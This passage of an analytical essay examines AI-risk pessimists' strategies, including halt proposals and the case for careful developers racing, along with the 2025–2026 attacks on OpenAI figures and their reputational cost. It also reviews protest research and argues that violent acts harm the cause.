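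In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. This was narrower than the complete stop to hardware and software progress that he had described in *AGI Ruin* as the only way to lift the deadline. He also insisted that China must see that the United States "is not seeking an advantage", whereas a pivotal act depends on having an overwhelming advantage.

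Yudkowsky and Soares do not want the halt to be permanent. They hope people will use the time to make humans more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and that these enhanced humans will then solve alignment. Several supporters of MIRI's new strategy doubted this plan. One thought copying a mind was many decades away, and another feared that even a kind person, given superhuman powers and millions of subjective years, would destroy everyone by accident.

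The 2025 book makes no exception for a trustworthy builder. LessWrong's page on it, *IABIED* (2025), quotes the thesis that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. MIRI said much the same that year about the field's present understanding. This view corresponds to the last row of the table, where a 0.4% chance of a halt is enough to make holding back the better choice. Yudkowsky and Soares could reach this view without changing their ethics, by concluding that no builder's AI would obey. If somebody solved alignment, the 2022 argument for acting first would apply again.

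Soares made the same case in 2026. He told an interviewer that he was as sure of the result as he would be of losing a chess game to Magnus Carlsen, though he could not say which piece would deliver checkmate. According to Gioino, when the interviewer asked what he would do with unlimited money, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and tell the AI companies, "No more chips for you guys." That would achieve much of what burning all GPUs would, without requiring a superintelligence.

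### The careful developer

Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, asked why the leading companies do not just stop if they are so worried. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that month, he had said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The usual defence is that others would carry on if they stopped. Anthropic has described its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the front. Yudkowsky reported in 2026 that AI researchers often give a similar reason for keeping their jobs.

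This argument requires only that the careful company's AI be safer than the one that would otherwise come first, not that it perform a pivotal act. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of survival if a careful developer wins the race and a 20% chance if a careless one does. If a careful company joins a race among careless ones and has a 40% chance of winning, humanity's overall chance rises from 20% to 32%. Anyone who thinks a halt is impossible should take a gain that large seriously. But joining also adds a competitor, and the extra pressure could make everyone test less. If that cuts both survival chances by more than three eighths, the company has made things worse by joining.

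On MIRI's assumptions, with a 0.5% chance for the careful developer and 0.1% for the careless one, joining the race adds only 0.16 percentage points. The company would cancel that gain if it lowered the chance of a successful halt by less than a fifth of a point, which it might do just by reassuring politicians that the work is in good hands. But it might also raise the chance of a halt. Coxon's warning and Hubinger's support for it reached so many people partly because both men had worked at a company that builds the technology. Soares had advised Coxon to consider organising his colleagues instead of resigning, and later said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him.

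Each side compares its plan with a different alternative. The careful developer expects a less careful company to win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction whichever company wins, so they see a halt as the only option worth considering. Christiano expects AI to keep improving in steps, with chances to use each system to make the next one safer. He has become more worried about the pace, and in November 2026 he publicly warned about building as fast as possible.

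Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argued that month that all these plans may be too slow. His median date for superintelligence, if nobody slows development, was around early 2028. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (2026), said it might or might not come within a year. Jurkovic thought that if the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause, or much slower development, within six to twelve months, so a treaty negotiated as quickly as New START would come too late. He recommended pressing the companies to slow down without waiting for governments, and lobbying California, which can pass its own laws. He would turn to Congress or the president only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

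His proposal is a practical test of the careful developer's argument. A company that races only because others will has no reason to continue if the others agree to stop and let outsiders check that they have. The company may doubt that every competitor would agree, especially those in other countries. But it can say publicly what agreement it would accept, and give independent assessors the access and staff time that Jurkovic says they need to make a pause verifiable.

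## The attacks of 2025 and 2026 and the harm to safety work

A halt treaty, an agreed pause and a new state law all depend on persuading people who do not expect AI to kill everyone. This gives pessimists another reason for restraint, because when someone who shares their belief does something reckless or violent, outsiders tend to blame everyone who holds it. Groups that had no part in the act may lose allies, meetings with officials and the public's attention. This counts against the gambler's third premise, that the act does not ruin a better chance.

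### Why one act can cost everyone else

A small change in an official's opinion of a campaign group can be enough to end a meeting, even if the official is careful not to read much into a crime by one stranger on the group's chat server. Suppose a legislator would benefit from meeting the group, but would suffer embarrassment 500 times as great as that benefit if somebody connected with it later attacked a company. The meeting is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack is below one in 500. If an attack elsewhere raises the legislator's estimate from one in 2,000 to one in 300, the group loses its meeting, although the legislator still thinks it 99.7% likely that nothing bad would happen. Plenty of other people want the same half hour, so the legislator loses little by refusing.

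The figures are invented, but campaigners do behave as if their access were this fragile. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how PauseAI US, which is separate from the global group, vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to keep its distance from extreme views.

The reputational argument has little force for pessimists who have given up on persuading anyone, because they see nothing left to damage. It also depends on the audience being undecided. Opponents who already think the movement is dangerous cannot think much worse of it after an attack, though the attack may help them convince others.

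### The Stop AI co-founder who disappeared

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, and Holly Elmore, who runs its American organisation, says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. Stop AI members blocked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, and Reichstadter staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic's. The blockades were unlawful, but the protesters acted openly and expected to answer for them in court. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre.

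Later that month Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders, Matthew Hall, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. On 21 November OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place, because callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". Stop AI expelled him and alerted security staff at the big AI companies, but said it knew of no specific threat. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes another activist, who said Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind and his door unlocked, and hoped he was alive. He was still missing in mid-April 2026. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that the warrant for his arrest was issued after he missed a court date on trespassing and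 other charges.

Because Kirchner disappeared, Stop AI lost its chance to question Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, under oath. Altman's lawyers had been trying to get the subpoena thrown out, and on the day of the lockdown a judge left that decision to the trial judge. Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* reports that, according to members, the subpoena lapsed because Kirchner missed a hearing about it. Hall, who had spent two and a half weeks looking for him, called this "definitely a heavy blow".

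The failed subpoena is the clearest loss in either case, but it is not quite the loss that the reputational argument predicts, because it failed over a defendant's absence and not because a court thought worse of the other defendants. There is less evidence of lost goodwill. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes a group struggling for attention in 2026, with only one news outlet at the press conference before the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers. Kaufmyn blamed short notice, because the court had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday. In August, International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she had gone to jail over the blockade and called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, though Reichstadter had already spent time in county jail awaiting trial.

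Other campaigners quickly distanced themselves from Kirchner. In the forum discussion *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US acknowledged that it had worked with him on a protest in February 2024, before Stop AI existed, and wrote that its mission was "to deliver a moral message, never a threat". Another participant criticised Stop AI for ending its response with "We WILL win" on a day when hundreds of people feared an attack.

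### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's property in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, reports that security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

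The statement also describes a document that police found on him. Its author says he has killed or tried to kill Altman, lists the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and devotes one part to "our impending extinction". Moreno-Gama had apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. In a passage relevant to the charge that peaceful pessimists must be insincere, the author says that, having decided to call on others to kill, he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere".

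If Moreno-Gama wrote that, he shared the critics' assumption that violence proves belief. Yudkowsky noted that some AI enthusiasts had been taunting pessimists on this point, but nobody has shown that the accused read the taunts, and he may have got the idea elsewhere. KTVZ reports that he talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with podcast hosts, a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in an attack unrelated to AI.

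His contact with activist groups seems to have been slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None called explicitly for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He attended no events. According to eWeek, he posted there as "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says the answer was a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

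PauseAI argues that peaceful movements give frightened people something to do, and that without them desperate individuals would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Moreno-Gama's case only partly supports this. PauseAI and Stop AI both discouraged him but don't seem to have changed his mind, and once he stopped posting on Stop AI's forum, its members could no longer argue with him. These accounts also come from groups with reputations to protect. PauseAI did disclose the awkward fact that a moderator had begun deleting his messages after the attack, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

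Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices in American law. California prosecutors added attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the state charges carry 19 years to life.

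He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had a history of autism and mental illness. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* quotes her accusing prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into one that could bring a life sentence. At a hearing on 8 July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, although the defence was not seeking that for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial, so as of July no court had tested the prosecutors' account.

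If the defence is right about the psychosis, the attack is poor evidence of how a high doom estimate affects people in general, though fear of extinction may still have influenced the choice of target. The role of psychosis mattered little to the movement's reputation, because people labelled the accused long before doctors or lawyers explained anything. Three days after the attack, the headline of Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called him an "AI doomer".

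### Gunfire in San Francisco and vandalism in Montreal

Early on 12 April somebody in a car apparently fired a shot near Altman's home. The evidence does not support the common assumption that this was a second attack. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) describes a car driving past a residence, and police arrested two people in their twenties on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm. OpenAI told Fox News that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home. Metro Weekly (2026) reported that police had released both people and prosecutors had not charged either, though the investigation was continuing.

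No link between the gunfire and AI has emerged. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) reported OpenAI's denial, but it also referred to "the attacks" and placed the shot in a 72-hour sequence with the firebombing. Readers who skimmed it could easily conclude that frightened activists had attacked Altman twice in three days.

Some opposition to AI has little to do with extinction. Days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that the police had named no suspect or motive, and that Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local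 officials over AI policies or data centres. Many residents dislike data centres for their noise and their effect on electricity bills. *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Extinction Rebellion activists targeted the site of a future Microsoft data centre in July.

The motive for the damage in Montreal that September is also uncertain. Maari (2026), in *« On vit dans une dystopie »*, reports that activists vandalised the offices of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, the night before a protest outside ALL IN, the largest AI event in Canada. Darth Sahara (2026), writing for the Russian site iXBT, reports that two offices were damaged. The vandals left graffiti calling on people to burn the data centres. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, introduces the story as a sign that fear of an AI doomsday was so intense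 that some people were no longer asking for regulation.

The slogan about data centres is weak evidence that fear of extinction motivated the vandals, since climate campaigners or angry neighbours could also have written it. If it did motivate them, Mila was a strange target, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could kill everyone. The attack would then have harmed the pessimists' cause by damaging a place where people take the danger seriously and by making everyone who warns about it look threatening.

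### How people used the attacks

Critics were blaming the pessimists before anyone attacked Altman. After Kirchner disappeared, a Techdirt article blamed "doomer rhetoric" for radicalising him. Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed the activist groups for years, told Goldman that young, anxious followers could become radicalised without anyone calling for violence. She said that predictions of imminent extinction by Yudkowsky and others made this unsurprising.

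San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, spoke more generally of "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Altman asked for calmer language in a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and child. The post also responded to a critical New Yorker investigation of how he had gathered power at OpenAI. That weekend, the attack gave readers a more sympathetic story about Altman to discuss than the investigation, although nobody can say how much attention it diverted.

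Safety organisations condemned the attack at once. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day, the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Yudkowsky responded with "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction". PauseAI complained that a few commentators were using one man's alleged crime to make peaceful advocates look like extremists. Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit Kairos encourages people to work on AI risk, did not think it fair to blame the safety community. But he accepted that people can mistake arguments about very high stakes for a justification of extreme acts, and said preventing this had to be a continuing effort.

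Elmore's experience is the best example of the harm to reputation. She was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and when she landed, reporters asked her about a man she had never worked with. She described alternating between lobbying she was proud of and answering for "this horrible event", and said that people were smearing her group. Her small organisation had to spend part of an important week explaining that it was not violent, though none of this shows that a member of Congress cancelled a meeting. Stop AI's members were anxious too. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important because organising gives people something else to do.

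In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges* (2026), the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the accused had wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. A document urging people to stop AI companies by killing their leaders could well meet that condition. The announcement did not mention PauseAI, Stop AI or any other group. By July, however, Kahan (2026) was reporting on the Israeli news site ynet that American security agencies were worried about the groups resisting AI, and that Kirchner's disappearance had raised fears of a violent campaign against companies and computing infrastructure.

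Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against treating all these groups as one. He distinguishes people who want to destroy technology by force from people who want governments to regulate or pause it. He thinks ignoring the second group is dangerous, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who in his account turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. If he is right, officials who shun peaceful campaigners after an attack make another attack more likely. One historical example is weak support for that, but the argument gives officials a practical reason to keep listening to those campaigners.

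### Whether the movement lost ground

Public concern about AI did not collapse after the firebombing. Jacob Coxon's resignation warning reached a huge audience in September, and Maari's report from Montreal that month described a growing protest movement in Canada and elsewhere. But the Hugging Face break-in happened between the firebombing and Coxon's resignation, and it gave people a much better reason to worry than anything an activist had done. Concern might have risen faster without the firebombing, or the publicity might have helped a little, and the rise alone doesn't show which.

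Polling is unlikely to separate these possibilities. When the attack happened, most Americans were already pessimistic about AI's future effects, mainly because of jobs and human relationships. If about half of people favoured a pause, and a pollster surveyed 1,000 just before the attack and another 1,000 just after, support would have to change by more than 4 percentage points to rule out sampling error at the usual standard. Detecting a change of 1 point would take about 19,000 people in each poll. Even then, the New Yorker investigation appeared in the same few days, so it could also have caused the change.

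Donations would be a more sensitive measure, because donors can stop giving without telling a pollster why. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, promptly condemned the attack, which suggests that the institute saw it as a threat to the cause and not as a reason to leave. Only the groups' monthly accounts would show whether smaller donors withdrew. New laws are a poor guide because legislators were already working on AI bills before April, and the break-in gave them a reason to hurry that was unrelated to the attack on Altman's house.

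The people who reached the largest audiences later in the year, such as Coxon and Christiano, mostly came from inside the industry. The attacks may have made protest groups less welcome without affecting how insiders were received, because people are unlikely to suspect a company's own researchers of planning to attack it. But reporters would probably have preferred insiders anyway, so this pattern is only weak evidence of reputational damage.

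Disruptive protest continued after the attacks. On 10 August police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). By December activists in San Francisco had moved on to hunger strikes and human barricades. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, still saw a gap between the urgency of safety advocates' warnings and their openness to drastic measures. Most of the movement seems to have responded to a year of attacks and alarming news by protesting more, without turning to violence as a few people are accused of doing.

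A reputational effect too small to measure could still matter a great deal on the pessimists' own figures. Suppose a pessimist puts survival at 5% and thinks that 4 of those 5 points depend on a treaty. An attack that made the treaty 1% less likely, cutting its contribution from 4 points to 3.96, would cause 3.2 million more deaths in expectation. An attack that made the treaty 1% more likely, by drawing attention to the danger, would save as many lives. Nobody could use a poll or set of accounts to distinguish the two outcomes, so an attacker who counted on the second could not know which one they had caused.

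## What research on protest says about violence

A single year of attacks cannot show whether violence hurts a cause. Researchers have a better chance of finding out by comparing many movements, or many places during the same unrest. Yudkowsky appealed to such research in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, writing that movements with nonviolent doctrines reach their goals more often, especially in countries with working police. He mentioned "statistics" without saying whose, and several readers asked to see them.

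### Comparing whole campaigns

The best-known statistics come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Chenoweth's data cover 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, according to R Street's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires*. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) reports that they found success rates of about 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones.

Their explanation is largely that more people can take part in nonviolent campaigns. Scientific American's *The Problem with Protesting Violence with Violence* quotes their 2011 book, which argues that nonviolent resistance "presents fewer obstacles to moral and physical involvement". A retired teacher can join a boycott but is unlikely to join a guerrilla army. Peaceful campaigns also keep their legitimacy more easily and win over some of their opponents.

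Chenoweth later found that both nonviolent and armed campaigns had become less successful since about 2010, and that armed ones still did worse. The 53% success rate therefore overstates a peaceful campaign's prospects today.

Movements do not choose their tactics at random, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A movement that faces a ruthless government may take up arms because peaceful protest is hopeless. Suppose campaigns succeed 70% of the time against weak governments and 20% against strong ones, whatever their tactics. If 66% of nonviolent campaigns but only 12% of violent ones faced a weak government, their success rates would be 53% and 26%, the same as the real figures. The real difference in opponents is probably less extreme, but it could explain part of the gap.

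Max Abrahms, another political scientist, concluded that terrorist groups seldom get what they demand, and that groups which mainly attack civilians do especially badly. In his account, people infer a group's aims from its actions, so a public under attack decides that the attackers want to destroy its society and sees no point in granting their demands. This would be a problem for pessimists, because attacking people would seem to contradict their demand that people be kept alive. Selection matters here too, because a group that could win by other means has less reason to turn to terrorism.

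### Riots and votes in 1968

Wasow reduced the selection problem for one set of riots. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, 137 protests in American cities turned violent. People are less likely to riot in the rain, and rainfall doesn't depend on how a county is going to vote. Wasow therefore used rainfall to predict where riots would happen, then compared how those places voted in November.

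In counties that were at least 90% white, he estimated that a violent protest nearby cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when there were few riots, had no detectable effect on the vote, as one would expect if rain mattered only because it kept people indoors.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Wasow compared counties without using the weather, the drop was only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Riots may have happened where Democrats were otherwise doing well, which would hide some of the damage. But rain may have made riots smaller as well as rarer, in which case the weather method overstates the effect of a riot simply occurring.

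The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, lost the 1968 election to Richard Nixon. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the riots, assuming that each affected county would have been about two points more Democratic. Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations.

Wasow thinks the news coverage explains much of this. He collected 3,213 newspaper articles about a random sample of protests by Black Americans. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests as in articles about violent ones, while "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent protests. Reporters still wrote about rights when the police attacked peaceful protesters, but they wrote about riots when protesters were violent and the police held back.

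Congress also reacted. President Johnson's anti-riot proposal had failed to gain support in March, but a week after King's death, Congress passed a civil rights law that included an anti-riot measure backed by conservatives. Wasow accepts that unrest may also have pushed officials to spend more on social programmes, but thinks violence greatly increases the risk of lasting repression.

His result might not apply to a few isolated attacks. More than 750 protests by Black Americans turned violent in the period he studied, and he says a smaller number might have had a different effect or none. The protesters were also a racial minority facing a hostile majority. White voters' prejudices shaped how they saw the riots, and AI pessimists do not face the same prejudices.

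### The Los Angeles exception

The 1992 Los Angeles riot seems to have helped its cause. On 29 April, a jury acquitted four white police officers who had been videotaped beating Rodney King, a Black man. The violence that followed killed 54 people. About a month later, Californians voted on proposals to fund public schools and universities, as they had two years earlier.

The political scientists Enos, Kaufman and Sands compared the results of the two elections in 1,676 voting precincts around the riot. Support for school spending rose by 4.9 percentage points more than support for university spending. They chose schools because people associated them with the needs of poor Black neighbourhoods, and used universities to account for changing attitudes to education in general. This difference was about 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters. In other large Californian counties,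 it was close to zero.

The researchers' summary in The Monkey Cage, *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire?* (2018), says that support rose most in the areas closest to the riots. It attributes the rise to new voters, because unprecedented numbers of people registered immediately afterwards, mostly as Democrats. A survey already under way at the time found no change in Black residents' support for education spending, which also suggests that the riot changed who voted more than what people thought.

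The 4.9-point estimate assumes that the riot did not change support for universities. If it made voters less willing to fund universities, the gap between support for schools and for universities would have widened even if support for schools had not risen. The researchers also had too few earlier elections to check whether the gap was already growing, though the pattern around the riot makes that explanation less likely.

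This result is compatible with Wasow's, because someone can vote for better schools and also for a presidential candidate who promises order. Violence may therefore help a local demand while hurting the party most likely to support the wider cause.

In *Violence, What is It Good for?*, Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023) argue that repeated waves of violent protest can wear down a government's resources and its will to refuse protesters' demands. They acknowledge that most earlier research found such protests ineffective. Their theory doesn't support an isolated attack, because it depends on repeated unrest.

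### Whether extremists help moderates

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide at random which protest each person reads about. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) used this method to study what they called the activist's dilemma. According to Ozden's *How effective are protests?*, people who read about extreme protests, such as a break-in at an animal-testing laboratory, became less supportive of the movement's goals. The dilemma is that extreme acts also attract more news coverage.

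*Does Violent Protest Backfire?* reports an experiment with 800 people in which violence made a group look less reasonable, so people identified with it less and supported it less. The paper also argues that violence increases support for whoever seems to oppose the violent group. In the dispute over AI, violence could therefore increase support for the AI companies.

A violent group can lose support while its moderate allies gain it. A movement's extreme members can raise or lower support for its moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this effect in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one group that used either peaceful or radical tactics, then about a moderate group that was described the same way to everyone.

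In the first experiment, a radical animal rights group blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the other group was radical and 5.01 when it was peaceful. In the second experiment, radical climate activists damaged property and threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel employees. Support for the moderates was 73.2, compared with 69.3 when the other group was peaceful.

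Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the first experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues found that the moderates looked less extreme by comparison, so people identified with them more.

Only radical tactics consistently had this effect. A radical agenda, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, barely increased support for the moderates. If the same is true of AI, a peaceful group's demand for a worldwide halt will not by itself make milder regulation look much more attractive.

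The experiments offer limited reassurance about violence. The radicals' tactics increased support for the moderate group but did not change support for climate policies or willingness to eat less meat. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues say makes a favourable contrast more likely. They warn that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the groups are closely linked. Critics of AI pessimists linked campaign groups to the attack on Altman's home, although those groups condemned it.

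Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests a positive effect. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polling from before and after a wave of protests in 2022 by Just Stop Oil, a British climate group. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in the result. Just Stop Oil was also disruptive without being violent, so we can learn little from its campaign about what an attempted murder would do.

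### The review in the comments

One of Yudkowsky's readers answered the request for statistics with conclusions from their own review of the research. The reader was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, 40% confident that they backfire, and 90% confident that peaceful protests work. The reader was probably Michael Dickens, whose review *Do Protests Work?* (2025) gives the same 90% figure. But Dickens deliberately left violence out of that review, so the other two figures must have another basis. He wrote that he would advise against violence whatever the research showed.

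Together, the reader's figures give violent protest a 20% chance of working, a 40% chance of making little difference and a 40% chance of backfiring. Those odds alone would not deter every desperate gambler, because the average result is positive if success would do more than twice as much good as backfiring would do harm. But the figures are for violent protests in general, and the chance that one attack brings about a worldwide halt is far below 20%.

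Another commenter thought 80% and 90% were too confident given how little good data exists. The reviewer replied that these figures were not high for a scientific question, because a single flawless study that barely reached statistical significance should multiply the odds by about five, moving someone from 50% to about 83%. The arithmetic is right, but all of these studies have flaws.

*Do protests work?* shows how thin the evidence is. Dickens searched for natural experiments, in which something outside the protesters' control, usually the weather, affected where people protested, and found five. He dropped the one on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests from his combined estimates because rain in several periods without protests seemed to predict the vote almost as well as rain during the protests did. Only Wasow's was about violent protest. Dickens rated Wasow's separate finding that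 nonviolent protest helped Democrats as low-quality evidence because it did not use the weather.

The evidence that peaceful protest works is also easy to weaken. Dickens estimated that protests raised the relevant vote share by 1.59 percentage points on average. When he assumed that for every study he had included, another had found no effect and was never published, the estimate fell to 0.80 points. He also disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and hoped to find that protests work.

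### Objections to the research

One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that publication bias makes violence look worse than it is, because nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve it. That pressure probably exists. A meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, which Dickens examined, found larger advantages for nonviolence in published work than in unpublished work, though the difference disappeared after controlling for the type of protest. But researchers have also published evidence that violent protest can work. The Los Angeles study appeared in a leading political science journal, and Wasow cites earlier work linking Black political violence to higher welfare spending.

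Another objection is that winners write the history, so successful violent movements may justify or erase what they did. Governments also prefer their subjects to believe that assassination never works, and a reader added that violent organisations can frighten people into not calling them violent. But a great deal of violence would have to be hidden to explain the whole gap in success rates. Suppose 53 of 100 supposedly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 52 of 200 violent ones. About 28 of the 53 peaceful successes would actually have to have been violent for the two success rates to be equal.

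The same reader pointed out that several former members of the Weather Underground now have prestigious university posts. Another replied that their careers do not show that the bombings advanced their political aims. The American and Russian revolutions are better counterexamples, since both succeeded by force. Yudkowsky had stressed that his claim was about countries with working police, and one commenter noted that this excludes Russia in 1917.

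### From mass campaigns to a worldwide halt

According to a 2024 feature in Nature, Chenoweth's work compares nonviolent campaigns with armed movements that want to replace a government. Such a campaign can succeed within one country, but a treaty to halt AI development needs the agreement of at least two powerful governments, and their successors have to keep it. Suppose a movement had to win separately in two countries, with a 53% chance in each using peaceful methods and a 26% chance using violent ones. Its chance of winning in both would be 28% with peaceful methods and 7% with violent ones. Nobody knows the real chances, and an open campaign may be impossible in China, but having to persuade several governments makes any disadvantage of violence worse.

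The research applies even less well to lone attackers. In the data Wasow used for the 1968 riots, an event counts as a violent protest only if at least 30 people took part, so one person attacking a house would not appear. In some ways, the attack on Altman's home is closer to the terrorism Abrahms studied than to a protest, because the alleged attacker had no crowd whose size could show how many people shared his grievance. The reviewer thought the attack was more like a protest than an uprising.

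This makes the studies weak evidence about how much harm one attacker does, but it also removes the best reasons to expect a benefit. One person cannot wear down a government as repeated riots might. After the attack on Altman's home, sympathetic neighbours had no immediate vote on what the attacker wanted, unlike Los Angeles voters, who had one on their schools. Extra publicity is also less useful now that Coxon's resignation has drawn so much attention to the danger.

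Pessimists cannot safely assume that peaceful protest will succeed, either. Dickens's natural experiments all covered large, nationwide American protests, and he suggests that a movement with more radical demands might be more likely to provoke a backlash. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* concludes that the effects of protest vary greatly and look more promising for attracting media attention than for changing public opinion. The effect also depends on a protest's size. Researchers estimated that each person who joined the 2009 Tea Party protests brought the Republicans about 12.6 extra votes in a later election. At that rate, a march of 500 people against AI would bring about 6,300 votes nationwide.
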